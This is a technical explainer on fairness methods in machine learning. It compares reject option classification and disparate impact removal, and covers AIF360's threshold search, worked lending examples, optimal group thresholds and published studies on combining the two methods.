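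Situational rejection performed about as well as plain ROC. Kamiran and colleagues prefer it for decisions that may end up in court, because comparing similar people from different groups is already an accepted way to show discrimination.

They also separate the part of the gap that a legitimate factor, such as longer working hours, can explain from the rest. In their experiments on Adult and the Dutch census, ROC reduced the unexplained part to almost zero for every factor they considered reasonable. Raising θ further removes the explained part too. A user who aims for an SPD of 0 therefore also removes differences that the researchers consider legitimate.

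### How AIF360 chooses the threshold and margin

The original method keeps the critical region centred on 0.5 and leaves the user to choose θ. In version 0.2.3 of AIF360, the class RejectOptionClassification moves the centre as well, and searches for the best combination on data with known labels:

1. It takes 100 thresholds, evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.99.
2. For each threshold it tries 50 margins, from 0 up to the distance between the threshold and the nearer end of the scale.
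3. It calculates the SPD and the balanced accuracy for all 5,000 pairs.
4. Among the pairs with an SPD between −0.05 and 0.05, it keeps the one with the highest balanced accuracy.

The user can change the limits, or replace the SPD with the average odds difference or the equal opportunity difference. Plain accuracy does not affect which pair is selected, so that pair may misclassify many more people than another that is just as fair.

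Moving the centre of the uncertain region lets the search cover every pair of group thresholds in which the unprivileged group's threshold is no higher than the privileged group's. Only the spacing of the grid limits which of these pairs it can try. The search cannot set a higher threshold for the unprivileged group, so it has no direct way to correct a model that already favours that group.

If no pair meets the fairness limits, version 0.2.3 issues a warning and picks the pair with the lowest SPD. The code compares signed values, so it ranks −0.30 below −0.10 and picks the setting that is worst for the unprivileged group. The default search should rarely fail to find a pair within the limits, because the highest thresholds usually select almost nobody from either group, which counts as parity. Failure is more likely if the user narrows the search or the model gives mostly scores very close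 to 0 or 1.

Version 0.2.3 dates from March 2020, according to piwheels. The current AIF360 documentation lists the same search settings and does not mention what happens when no pair qualifies. The release notes for versions 0.4.0 (AIF360, 2021), 0.6.0 (AIF360, 2024) and 0.6.1, the current version, list no change to ROC. The flaw has therefore probably survived, but release notes can omit small fixes, so it is safer to check the code or at least heed the warning. Holistic AI's version runs the same search but falls back on the pair with the smallest gap in either direction.

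AIF360 has a second version of ROC, designed to work with the machine-learning library scikit-learn. It uses a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1 unless the user runs a separate search. The example search in the AIF360 documentation excludes settings with an SPD below −0.1 but sets no upper limit, so it could accept a setting that strongly favours the unprivileged group.

### The toolkit's own demonstration

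The AIF360 notebook *RejectOptionClassification* applies the search to three datasets. It trains a logistic regression on 70% of the records, chooses the settings on 15% (the validation data) and reports results for the last 15% (the test data). The baseline uses the single threshold with the highest balanced accuracy on the validation data. The table shows the results when the search uses the SPD.

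| Dataset and attribute | Balanced accuracy on test data, before → after | SPD on test data, before → after | SPD on validation data, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.742 → 0.597 | −0.358 → −0.034 | −0.044 |
| Adult, race | 0.742 → 0.620 | −0.228 → 0.001 | −0.001 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.652 → 0.646 | −0.003 → 0.041 | 0.043 |
| German Credit, age | 0.652 → 0.632 | −0.323 → −0.104 | −0.033 |
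| COMPAS, sex | 0.677 → 0.675 | −0.272 → −0.031 | 0.023 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.677 → 0.651 | −0.249 → 0.058 | −0.047 |

In the notebook, balanced accuracy on Adult by sex fell by 14.5 points, whereas plain accuracy in the 2018 paper fell by less than five. The two results are compatible. The notebook's baseline threshold is only 0.267, which selects many more people than a threshold of 0.5 and produces a gap about twice as large, so ROC has more to correct. The notebook's model also uses only race, sex, age in decades and years of education, which allow at most 252 combinations. Many people therefore share the same score, and a small threshold change can alter all their outcomes at once.

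The chosen settings for Adult by sex were a threshold of 0.505 and a margin of 0.182, which give a threshold of 0.323 for women and 0.687 for men, compared with 0.267 for everyone in the baseline. ROC made it harder for both groups to get a favourable prediction, and much harder for men, so the gap closed without any woman gaining one.

The limits of ±0.05 apply only to the validation data. On the test data, German Credit by age and COMPAS by race both fell outside them, and the SPD for COMPAS changed sign. For German Credit by sex, the test data had almost no gap before ROC, which created a four-point gap in favour of women. With only 150 people in the German Credit test set, chance alone can produce differences of this size.

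The search can also select a margin of 0, which means that only the shared threshold changes and no predictions are reassigned by group. This happened on German Credit, grouped by age, when the notebook used the equal opportunity difference instead of the SPD. The equal opportunity difference was −0.02 on the validation data but −0.43 on the test data, worse than the −0.36 before ROC.

### Is the bias really near the boundary?

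The experiments so far show that ROC can close a gap, but not that the people it reassigns are the ones who suffered discrimination. Kamiran and colleagues tried to test this by training a model on the 1971 Dutch census and testing it on the 2001 census, in which the gap in economic status between men and women was less than half as large. Accuracy rose at first as they increased θ, and began to fall only once the gap in the predictions had narrowed to about 20 points. Many of the reassigned predictions therefore matched the 2001 labels better than the original predictions did.

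This is the paper's best evidence for the method, but it is indirect. Women's employment changed a lot in those thirty years for reasons other than the fairness of individual decisions. Any method that moved predictions towards the smaller gap of 2001 might also have gained accuracy.

A model's uncertainty is also an unreliable guide to biased human decisions. A score near 0.5 means that the model can't reliably predict a person's label, perhaps because the features leave out something important. It does not mean that a human decision maker hesitated. If an employer turned down nearly every woman over 50, a model trained on those records would confidently predict refusal for such women. Their scores might be 0.05, so ROC would not reach them until θ was 0.95, when it would also reassign almost everyone else. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Reject Option Classification* lists bias in confident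 predictions among the technique's limitations.

Lenders and colleagues designed their classifier for such cases. It first looks for groups that the model treats differently from otherwise similar people, such as black women in their thirties who work in management. It then compares each member of such a group with the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar other people in the training data. If the share with a high income differs by more than 0.3, the classifier treats a low-income prediction as unfair. What happens next depends on how certain the model is:

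| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of unfairness | Keep it | Pass it to a person |
| Signs of unfairness | Pass it to a person | Reverse it |

Only the reversal of uncertain predictions resembles ROC, and it requires evidence about the individual case as well as group membership. In the census experiment, this method reduced the largest gap in wrongly classed high earners from 40 points to 20, again with 20% of cases withheld. Accuracy was 80%, three points lower than when the classifier abstained on uncertainty alone. The gaps shrank less on criminal records from Wisconsin, and Lenders and colleagues attribute this to an overly strict test for unfairness.

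The reviewer also sees the comparison behind each unfairness warning, a check with no equivalent in ROC. In one of the paper's examples, many of the similar white men had more education and worked longer hours than the woman they were compared with, so a reviewer might reasonably keep her low-income prediction.

### When the scores are wrong

ROC also depends on calibration, meaning that among people who score 0.6, for example, about 60% should have the favourable label. Some classifiers, such as naive Bayes, are badly calibrated. Because naive Bayes counts related features as separate evidence, its scores tend to be too close to 0 or 1. Few people then score between 0.4 and 0.6, so θ = 0.6 changes few predictions. A larger θ can still close the gap, but the cost ratio θ/(1 − θ) no longer describes the trade-off the user is making.

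Miscalibration is harder to handle when it differs between the groups. If a model underestimates women's chances by 0.1 and is right about men's, a woman with a score of 0.45 has a true chance of 0.55. The original rule changes her refusal to an approval, which improves accuracy. It also changes the approval of a man with a score of 0.55 to a refusal, which reduces accuracy because his true chance is also 0.55. AIF360 measures performance on real labels, so it can partly compensate by moving the centre of the critical region, but the scores must still rank people within each group roughly correctly.

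Schreuder and Chzhen prove a related result for their abstaining classifier. With enough unlabelled data, it gets as close to parity as the user wants, however poor the scores are. Accuracy has no such protection. Its error rate can exceed that of the best possible classifier under the same constraints by up to

(3/ᾱ) × average error of the scores + a term that shrinks as the data grow

where ᾱ is the share of cases that the classifier decides. If it decides 90% of cases and the scores are off by 0.05 on average, the first term alone allows almost 17 additional percentage points of error. The actual loss may be far smaller. For ROC too, reaching parity is no evidence that the scores were good, and anything that changes the scores, including a different repair level in DIR, calls for a new margin.

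### A recent alternative

In *BiasGuard*, Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a post-processing method that looks for bias without using uncertainty. It changes a person's protected attribute, for instance from female to male, and runs the model again. If the decision changes, the method generates artificial records of similar people from the other group and averages the person's score with theirs, giving the person's own score half the weight. Otherwise it keeps the original prediction.

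Cohen-Inger and colleagues report that, across their experiments, BiasGuard improved fairness by 31% and lowered accuracy by 0.09% compared with no mitigation. They also report that it improved fairness more than existing post-processing methods did. Their main fairness measure was equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups, but they also measured the disparate impact ratio.

BiasGuard also works only if the model uses the protected attribute directly. A model trained without that column makes the same prediction whichever group is listed in the record, even if postcodes or job titles reveal the group. BiasGuard is therefore poorly suited to use with DIR, which requires the user to drop the protected column before training. ROC still works when the model is trained without that column, because it needs the protected attribute only when it reassigns the predictions.

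## Why can using both cost more accuracy than using one?

DIR and ROC both tend to lower the privileged group's selection rate and raise the unprivileged group's. If DIR has already closed the gap and ROC uses a margin chosen for the original data, ROC pushes the unprivileged group's rate above the privileged group's and reverses many predictions that were probably right. Even with a well-chosen margin, the combination can lose accuracy, because DIR can remove information the classifier needs to rank people, and ROC cannot restore it.

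### A worked example

Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from each group, and each score is the applicant's true probability of repaying. In the privileged group, 50 people score 0.8, 20 score 0.6, 10 score 0.4 and 20 score 0.2. In the unprivileged group, 20 people score 0.8, 10 score 0.6, 20 score 0.4 and 50 score 0.2.

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 70 privileged and 30 unprivileged applicants, so the SPD is −0.40. The lender can expect to be right about 74 of the 100 people in each group, for an expected accuracy of 74%. In the privileged group, 40 of the 50 people at 0.8 and 12 of the 20 at 0.6 will repay, while 6 of the 10 at 0.4 and 16 of the 20 at 0.2 would have defaulted.

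ROC with a margin of 0.15 has a critical region from 0.35 to 0.65. It refuses the 20 privileged applicants at 0.6 and approves the 20 unprivileged applicants at 0.4, which leaves 50 approvals in each group. Each reversal lowers the chance of a correct decision from 60% to 40%. The 40 reversals result in 8 fewer correct decisions out of 200, and accuracy falls to 70%.

Disparate impact removal (DIR) can treat the score as a feature and repair it. The table lists each group from highest score to lowest, with ties in random order.

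| Position within the group | Privileged score | Unprivileged score | Fully repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 21–30 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 31–50 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 51–70 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 71–80 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 81–100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender now approves the top 50 people in each group. These decisions are the same as under ROC, so accuracy is again 70% and the SPD is 0.

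If the lender then runs ROC on the repaired scores and keeps the margin of 0.15, ROC refuses the privileged applicants in positions 31–50 and approves the unprivileged applicants in positions 51–70. It again reverses 40 decisions, but for different people. These privileged applicants have a repaired score of 0.6 and a true probability of 0.8. These unprivileged applicants have a repaired score of 0.4 and a true probability of 0.2. Each reversal lowers the chance of a correct decision from 80% to 20%, so accuracy drops by another 12 points.

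| | Approved, privileged | Approved, unprivileged | Accuracy | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 70 | 30 | 74% | −0.40 |
| ROC, margin 0.15 | 50 | 50 | 70% | 0 |
| Full repair | 50 | 50 | 70% | 0 |
| Full repair, then ROC with margin 0.15 | 30 | 70 | 58% | +0.40 |
| Full repair, then ROC with a refitted margin | 50 | 50 | 70% | 0 |

In the last row, the lender chooses the margin again after the repair. The repaired scores already give parity, so the best margin is 0 and ROC changes nothing. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) makes the same general point that a single threshold is enough when the scores already satisfy statistical parity.

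A partial repair needs a smaller margin. At a repair level of 0.3, the privileged applicants at 0.6 move to 0.54 and the unprivileged applicants at 0.4 move to 0.46, so a margin of 0.05 is enough for parity. Keeping the original margin of 0.15 does no harm until the repair level reaches 0.75, when the SPD jumps from 0 to +0.40. With finer scores, the overshoot would grow gradually.

### Why the two methods make the same decisions

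ROC and full repair would also match with numbers other than those in the example. At each rank, the repaired score is the average of the two groups' scores, so it crosses 0.5 where the privileged score is as far above 0.5 as the unprivileged score is below it. If that distance is m, approving everyone above that rank is the same as using a threshold of 0.5 + m for the privileged group and 0.5 − m for the unprivileged group. ROC uses these same thresholds when its margin is set to equalize selection rates.

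With a single score, DIR and ROC therefore make the same correction. Using both is redundant if the lender refits the margin and overcorrects if the lender does not.

### The most accurate way to reach parity

Real models use many features, so the general case needs a different argument. It starts from the most accurate decisions possible when selecting from both groups at the same rate.

Let p and q be the privileged and unprivileged groups' shares of the population, and let η be a person's true probability of having a favourable label. Approving someone is right with probability η, and refusing them is right with probability 1 − η. Approval therefore adds 2η − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. If f is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, then

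accuracy = constant + p × E₁[(2η − 1)f] + q × E₀[(2η − 1)f]

where E₁ is the average over the privileged group and E₀ the average over the unprivileged group. Parity requires E₁[f] = E₀[f]. To include this condition, subtract a penalty μ × (E₁[f] − E₀[f]) from the accuracy and collect the terms:

constant + E₁[f × (p(2η − 1) − μ)] + E₀[f × (q(2η − 1) + μ)]

To maximise this sum, approve each person for whom the inner bracket is positive. This gives one threshold per group:

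- privileged group: η > 1/2 + μ/(2p)
- unprivileged group: η > 1/2 − μ/(2q)

When μ is chosen so that these thresholds produce equal selection rates, the penalty is zero for this rule, as it is for every rule that satisfies parity. A more accurate rule with parity would therefore have a higher penalised sum, which is impossible because the thresholds already maximise it.

In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) derive this rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to design a statistical test. They also show that smaller values of μ give the most accurate rules for larger gaps. Raising μ from 0 until the gap closes traces the whole Pareto front, the set of best possible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. The gap never widens as μ rises, so a computer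 can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range.

Two more recent papers use the same rule. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) rewrites the thresholds for a model's log-odds. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to estimate the best achievable trade-off from people's scores and groups alone. A developer could use this estimate to check how far a stack falls short of the best trade-off. On Adult, with scores from a logistic regression, the estimated optimum had a lower error than all the fairness algorithms in the paper's comparison.

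### Why group size matters

The formulas move the smaller group's threshold further because changing a group's selection rate by one percentage point changes the decisions for 1% of its members, which is fewer people in a smaller group. In the Adult dataset, women make up about a third of the records, so their threshold should move about twice as far as men's.

The original ROC shifts both thresholds by the same amount, which is therefore optimal only when the groups are equally large. Suppose the privileged group makes up 80% of applicants, the gap in selection rates is 20 points, and moving either group's threshold by 0.01 changes its selection rate by one point. ROC moves both thresholds by 0.10 and loses 1 point of accuracy. The best rule raises the privileged threshold by 0.04, lowers the unprivileged one by 0.16, and loses 0.64 points. AIF360 can reach these thresholds because it also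 moves the centre of the critical region.

However, AIF360 searches for the highest balanced accuracy rather than the highest plain accuracy. Zeng and colleagues extend their result to errors that are weighted unequally, which covers balanced accuracy. The thresholds then shift from a starting point equal to the share of people with a favourable label, about 0.25 on Adult, instead of from 0.5. The smaller group's threshold still moves further.

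DIR can find the best thresholds without a search when there is one continuous feature and the chance of a favourable label rises with it in both groups. After full repair, a classifier without group membership as an input learns the average chance at each rank, p × privileged chance + q × unprivileged chance. This average crosses 0.5 exactly at the thresholds derived above, so full repair alone is as accurate as any method that reaches parity, and adding ROC with a margin above 0 cannot raise accuracy.

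### Why a stack cannot beat the optimum

DIR, the classifier and ROC together form a single rule that assigns a decision to each combination of features and group. The derivation covers every such rule, including those that make some decisions at random, so no stack can be more accurate at parity than applying the two thresholds to the true probabilities.

The same limit applies to any single method, and Zeng and colleagues designed a pre-processing, an in-processing and a post-processing method that can each reach it. The first changes how many records from each group have each label, the second weights errors differently in each group, and the third sets the thresholds directly. In a simulation where the best possible accuracy at parity was 72.7%, logistic regression reached 72.2% with each method. A developer who has used one of these methods well has little to gain from adding another.

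DIR does not aim for this optimum. In experiments on Adult, COMPAS and a law school dataset, Zeng and colleagues found that DIR had satisfactory accuracy but did not reach parity. They tested repair levels only up to 0.95, and they describe DIR as aligning the groups' scores, whereas Feldman and colleagues proposed repairing each feature separately. Their result still illustrates that parity in the training data does not guarantee parity in the predictions. ROC could close the remaining gap. But if the unrepaired model's scores are good, applying a separate threshold to each group's scores could close the whole gap with at least as much accuracy.

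Zeng and colleagues also prove that each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) reports average accuracy on Adult of 80.8% with an allowed gap of up to 14 points, 80.5% at 10, 80.0% at 6 and 79.1% at 0. The loss keeps growing beyond parity, which is why overcorrection lowers accuracy so much. In the lender example, the first 40 points of change in the SPD lowered accuracy by 4 points and the next 40 lowered it by 12.

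### Information that repair removes

After DIR fully repairs a single score, the lender can still pick out the most promising applicants in each group. But with several features, DIR can change applicants' overall order even though it preserves their ranks on each feature.

Suppose an applicant's chance of repaying depends on the sum of income points and payment-history points. Income points are spread evenly from 0 to 40 in the privileged group and from 0 to 20 in the unprivileged group, while payment-history points have the same distribution in both. Full repair multiplies privileged applicants' income points by 0.75 and unprivileged applicants' income points by 1.5, so that both groups range from 0 to 30.

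The table shows two unprivileged applicants.

| | Income points | History points | Original total | Repaired income points | Repaired total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 10 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 35 |
| Second applicant | 18 | 11 | 29 | 27 | 38 |

The first applicant is the better risk, but the second has the higher repaired total. To recover the original order, the classifier would have to multiply repaired income by 4/3 for privileged applicants and by 2/3 for unprivileged ones. It cannot do that without group membership as an input, so it has to use one weight between the two, near 1, for everyone.

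ROC uses each applicant's group, but its only other input is the final score, so any threshold that approves the first applicant also approves the second. The classifier can't correct the order either, because it is trained on the features without the group. Putting the protected column back before training would restore the order only by letting the classifier reverse the repair.

Accuracy also falls when people with different chances of repaying get the same score. Suppose a group contains 10 people with a 0.8 chance of repaying and 10 with a 0.4 chance. A lender that can tell them apart approves the first 10, refuses the others, and expects 14 correct decisions. If all 20 have the same score, the lender can expect 12 correct decisions from approving everyone or 8 from refusing everyone. Dropping the columns that DIR cannot rank may lose further information.

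### How repair changes the critical region

In the lender example, 60 of the 200 applicants had scores between 0.35 and 0.65 before repair, and 80 did after full repair. Repair tends to lower high scores in the privileged group and raise low scores in the unprivileged group, which can bring more people close to the threshold.

Repair can greatly increase the number of people within the same margin, but it can also greatly reduce it. When the features become less informative, a model's scores move towards the overall share of favourable labels. This share is about 0.25 in Adult and 0.7 in German Credit, so on either dataset a weaker model may leave fewer people near 0.5.

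Repair also changes what the scores mean. In the lender example, a repaired score of 0.6 corresponds to a true probability of 0.8 for privileged applicants and 0.4 for unprivileged ones. These average to 0.6, so the score looks well calibrated across both groups combined, but it is too low for privileged applicants and too high for unprivileged ones. Some people near the threshold after repair may therefore be fairly clear cases, and reversing their predictions would reduce accuracy more than reversing uncertain ones.

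A developer who uses both methods has to choose the margin with scores from the model trained on repaired data.

### Evidence for adjusting the thresholds alone

This theory assumes true probabilities, which nobody has. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) is the largest test of how well the theory holds up with real models. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on US census surveys and a medical expenditure survey to test whether any fairness method could beat a single accurate model with a separate threshold for each group.

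The main experiment had five prediction tasks, such as income and employment, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. The protected attribute was race, with four groups. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, 50 versions of each of 20 methods. Some were ordinary classifiers, and others added a pre-processing or in-processing fairness method.

A fairness method may look good only because someone paired it with a better classifier, so comparing methods directly would be misleading. Cruz and Hardt therefore first "unprocessed" every model by giving each group the threshold that maximised accuracy, regardless of fairness. They then took the model that was most accurate after this step and adjusted its group thresholds to meet fairness limits of varying strictness.

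On all five tasks, the adjusted versions of that model matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within the 95% confidence intervals. The result also held when the data included only white and Black people, and on the medical survey, which had 49,075 records and much wider confidence intervals.

On three of the five tasks, however, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method. For travel time and employment, this was the correlation remover, a pre-processing method that removes linear correlation between the features and the protected attribute. For predicting whether people had moved home, it was an in-processing method. The best combination on these tasks therefore stacked two mitigations. Cruz and Hardt take this as a sign that the fairness methods had produced more accurate scores. Chance may also have contributed, since the winner was the best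 of 1,000 models.

The study supports the general approach of training the most accurate model available and adjusting only the thresholds. It did not include DIR or ROC, so it does not show how much accuracy they lose together. It also measured equalized odds (equal true positive and false positive rates across groups) instead of SPD.

Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because of problems with the data. The coding in German Credit makes it impossible to recover a customer's sex accurately, which casts doubt on every result by sex for that dataset.

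### When adjusting the predictions fails

Adjusting a finished model can also make it useless, even when a good fair classifier exists. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case, again for equalized odds, where this happens to the most accurate classifier.

In a numerical example, half of all applicants repay, and the lender knows only which of two groups each applicant belongs to and whether their payment record is good. Group membership correctly predicts repayment for 90% of applicants, and the payment record does so for 80%. The most accurate classifier approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other, which gives 90% accuracy. A later correction that uses only this decision and the group cannot distinguish people within a group, because the two contain the same information. It can therefore equalise the error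 rates only by treating everyone alike, which reduces accuracy to 50%. A classifier that used only the payment record would have equal error rates and 80% accuracy.

ROC would avoid this failure if it had accurate scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The table shows the true probabilities of repayment.

| | Good payment record | Poor payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged group | 0.97 | 0.69 |
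| Unprivileged group | 0.31 | 0.03 |

With a margin of 0.2, ROC rejects the privileged applicants who score 0.69 and approves the unprivileged applicants who score 0.31. Its decisions then follow the payment record exactly.

Scores do not always solve the problem. In another example, Woodworth and colleagues restrict the model to a small number of features, and it uses group membership instead of the payment record. Its scores therefore don't distinguish between members of the same group. Removing the protected column before training would force the model to use the payment record. DIR already requires this, but the benefit comes from removing the column, not from repairing the features.

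Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training has to take fairness into account. They propose training a classifier under an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, then correcting its predictions with the other half. They prove that this method makes nearly the best possible use of a limited sample, although the training step is too slow to compute in general. Their result supports combining two stages in theory, but those stages are in-processing and post-processing, and they were designed together.

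### When could stacking still help?

Stacking DIR and ROC can improve on ROC alone when the original model ranks people badly. Feldman and colleagues' invented test scores, in which women average 550 and men 400, can illustrate this. Suppose women score higher only because more of them took preparation courses, and later job performance depends on how people compare with others of their own sex. A model that does not know applicants' sex would then predict performance better from the repaired scores than from the original ones, so ROC would start from a better ranking. A flexible model with access to sex and enough data could learn the same pattern without DIR.

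Small samples weaken the theoretical case against stacking, because the model's scores may be far from the true probabilities. The minimax paper shows that estimating the group thresholds from limited data can also add error. But DIR is no easier to estimate, because it requires the whole distribution of every feature in each group, while ROC requires only a threshold for each group.

DIR can be useful when the margin is limited. In the lender example, capping the margin at 0.05 would stop ROC from changing any decisions, because nobody scores between 0.45 and 0.55. Applying DIR with a repair level of 0.3, then ROC with a margin of 0.05, reaches parity. But the decisions are the same as with a margin of 0.15 and no repair, so the lender complies with the cap even though the cap no longer limits the effect on decisions.

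Other fairness measures can require different rules. Zeng and colleagues show that group thresholds are still optimal for equal opportunity and equalized odds, though the formulas differ. Group thresholds are not always enough for measures that compare how often predictions are correct. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that, if the people selected from each group must be equally likely to have a favourable label, the best rule sometimes selects the least promising members of one group. Benger and Ligett study a stricter condition that also covers the people who are refused, and find the most accurate rule using only calibrated scores and group membership. ROC may therefore be the wrong method for these measures, but that alone does not justify adding DIR.

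Finally, the labels may be biased. Suppose the 20 unprivileged applicants with a recorded repayment chance of 0.4 would have a chance of 0.6 without discrimination. Measured against the corrected chances, the lender's original decisions and the decisions after ROC or full repair alone are all 72% accurate, so the apparent four-point loss from using one method disappears. But full repair followed by ROC with the old margin is still only 60% accurate. The best decisions would approve 70 privileged and 50 unprivileged applicants and be 74% accurate, so in this case even exact parity would overcorrect for the bias in the labels.

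## What happened when the two methods were tested together?

Two studies have tested DIR and ROC together on real data, and their results seem to conflict. In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) compared 60 versions of a classifier, and the one with DIR and ROC ranked 59th for accuracy. In *Influence of Data Processing on the Algorithm Fairness vs. Accuracy Trade-off*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Salvi (2024) found that the same pair usually gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

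The two studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Ghai and colleagues ranked accuracy on its own, whereas Salvi subtracted the remaining unfairness from accuracy. But the studies also seem to differ on how much adding DIR to ROC reduces accuracy, and neither gives enough detail to explain why.

### Sixty pipelines on four datasets

Ghai and colleagues tested whether several mitigations make a classifier fairer than one does. They took nine methods from AIF360: two for pre-processing, four for in-processing and three for post-processing. They used at most one method at each stage, which gives 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 pipelines. One pipeline has no mitigation, nine have one method, 26 have two and 24 have three.

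Every pipeline used a linear model, usually logistic regression. The datasets were Adult (grouped by sex), COMPAS (by race), and German Credit and Bank Marketing (both by age). Ghai and colleagues randomly split each dataset into 70% training and 30% test data, repeated this three times and averaged the results.

They left every method at its default settings. For DIR, this means full repair. For ROC, it means the search described earlier for the highest balanced accuracy with an SPD between −0.05 and 0.05. Ghai's later dissertation, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), leaves tuning such settings to future work.

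Each method worked on the output of the one before, so ROC probably chose its thresholds from the scores of a model trained on repaired data. An outdated margin, as in the lender example, is therefore unlikely to have caused the low rank. Ghai and colleagues do not say whether they also repaired the test records or whether they dropped the protected column before training.

### Where the combination ranked

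Ghai and colleagues ranked the pipelines by their average result across the four datasets. They list only the ten best and ten worst for each measure, so a pipeline on neither list ranked from 11th to 50th.

The table includes the F1 score, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct favourable predictions, FP the number of wrong favourable ones and FN the number of wrong unfavourable ones. It also includes exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR), an in-processing method that trains a series of classifiers with different penalties for errors and chooses among them at random. A high SPD rank means a small gap in either direction.

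| Pipeline | Accuracy | F1 score | Theil index | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 1 | 5 | 8 | 56 |
| DIR | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11–50 |
| ROC | 11–50 | 11–50 | 11–50 | 11–50 |
| DIR + ROC | 59 | 11–50 | 6 | 11–50 |
| DIR + EGR | 5 | 4 | 3 | 11–50 |
| DIR + EGR + ROC | 4 | 1 | 1 | 11–50 |

DIR alone was more accurate than every pipeline except the one with no mitigation. ROC alone ranked outside the bottom ten for accuracy, but the two together ranked nearly last. Ghai and colleagues point out that the ranks do not show how much accuracy was lost. If many pipelines had similar accuracy, a small loss could have moved DIR + ROC down many places.

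DIR + ROC's lower accuracy did not come with outstanding parity. ROC searches for a small SPD, yet DIR + ROC missed the top ten on that measure. Of the ten measures for which Ghai and colleagues published rankings, it made the top ten only on the Theil index.

Only one pipeline was less accurate than DIR + ROC. It combined optimized preprocessing, which transforms the dataset before training, with a fairness-aware training method. Optimized preprocessing had technical problems on Bank Marketing, so the averages for pipelines that used it may not cover all four datasets. Among the 40 pipelines without it, DIR + ROC was the least accurate.

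Five of the ten least accurate pipelines ended with ROC, and all five began with a pre-processing method. The five pipelines that used ROC without pre-processing were all more accurate than these ten. ROC therefore seems to have reduced accuracy more when another method had already changed the data. This fits the explanation that the repair makes the model's scores worse estimates of people's true chances.

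### Low accuracy with a good Theil index

DIR + ROC ranked 59th on accuracy but sixth on the Theil index, even though both are calculated from errors. The ranks can differ this much because the index penalises wrongful refusals much more heavily than wrongful approvals.

Suppose 25 of 100 people have a favourable label. A strict model approves 20 people, 15 of whom have that label. A lenient model approves 44, 22 of whom have it.

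| | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 10 | 3 |
| Wrongful approvals | 5 | 22 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| F1 score | 66.7% | 63.8% |
| Theil index (lower is fairer) | 0.124 | 0.082 |

The lenient model is ten points less accurate than the strict one, but it has a better Theil index and an F1 score only three points lower. DIR + ROC was similarly near the bottom on accuracy but not on F1. The lenient model also has higher balanced accuracy, so AIF360's search would select it over the strict one if both met the fairness limits.

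Ghai and colleagues did not test this explanation. It also cannot fully explain the result, because ROC alone uses the same search and did not rank in the bottom ten on accuracy. DIR probably also contributed to the good Theil index, since nine of the ten best pipelines on that index included it.

### A third method that restored the accuracy

Adding EGR between DIR and ROC raised the accuracy rank from 59th to fourth. The three-method pipeline also had the best F1 score and Theil index. Its F1 score was only 0.3% better than the unmitigated model's. Ghai and colleagues think this difference may come from the uneven numbers of favourable and unfavourable labels.

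The paper does not explain why EGR helped so much. ROC may have changed few predictions once EGR had trained the model, since DIR + EGR ranked fifth on accuracy and DIR + EGR + ROC ranked fourth. This could happen if EGR had already narrowed the gap, or if the model's scores were so close to 0 or 1 that few people fell inside the critical region.

Adding DIR to EGR + ROC improved the accuracy rank but moved the SPD rank from ninth to outside the top ten. The effect of DIR on accuracy therefore depends on the training method, and the result for DIR + ROC may not hold for classifiers other than logistic regression.

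### What additional methods did on average

Ghai and colleagues also sorted the pipelines by the number of mitigation methods and counted how often the gap between groups was smaller than one percentage point, across seven measures of group fairness. The gap was that small in 2% of cases with no mitigation and in only 12% with three methods.

The fairness benefit levelled off after the second method. When Ghai and colleagues compared averages for each fairness measure and dataset, a single method beat two in 44% of cases, and three methods were as likely to beat two as to lose to them. Utility, which they measured by accuracy and F1, kept falling, and was worse with three methods than with two in 75% of comparisons. The researchers therefore suggest that developers should usually stop at two methods and add a third only in specific situations.

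These comparisons count how often one average beat another, not by how much. They also group very different methods together, so the average for two methods is weak evidence about DIR + ROC in particular.

Results for individual fairness were mixed. The consistency score, which measures how often similar people get the same prediction, improved slightly as the number of methods increased. The average Theil index got worse, although DIR + ROC ranked sixth on that measure.

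Ghai and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the correlation between the F1 score and the size of the SPD. The correlation was 0.68 with no mitigation, then 0.26, 0.11 and −0.06 with one, two and three methods. They think the decline suggests that a high F1 score and high fairness are more likely to occur together when a pipeline uses more mitigation methods.

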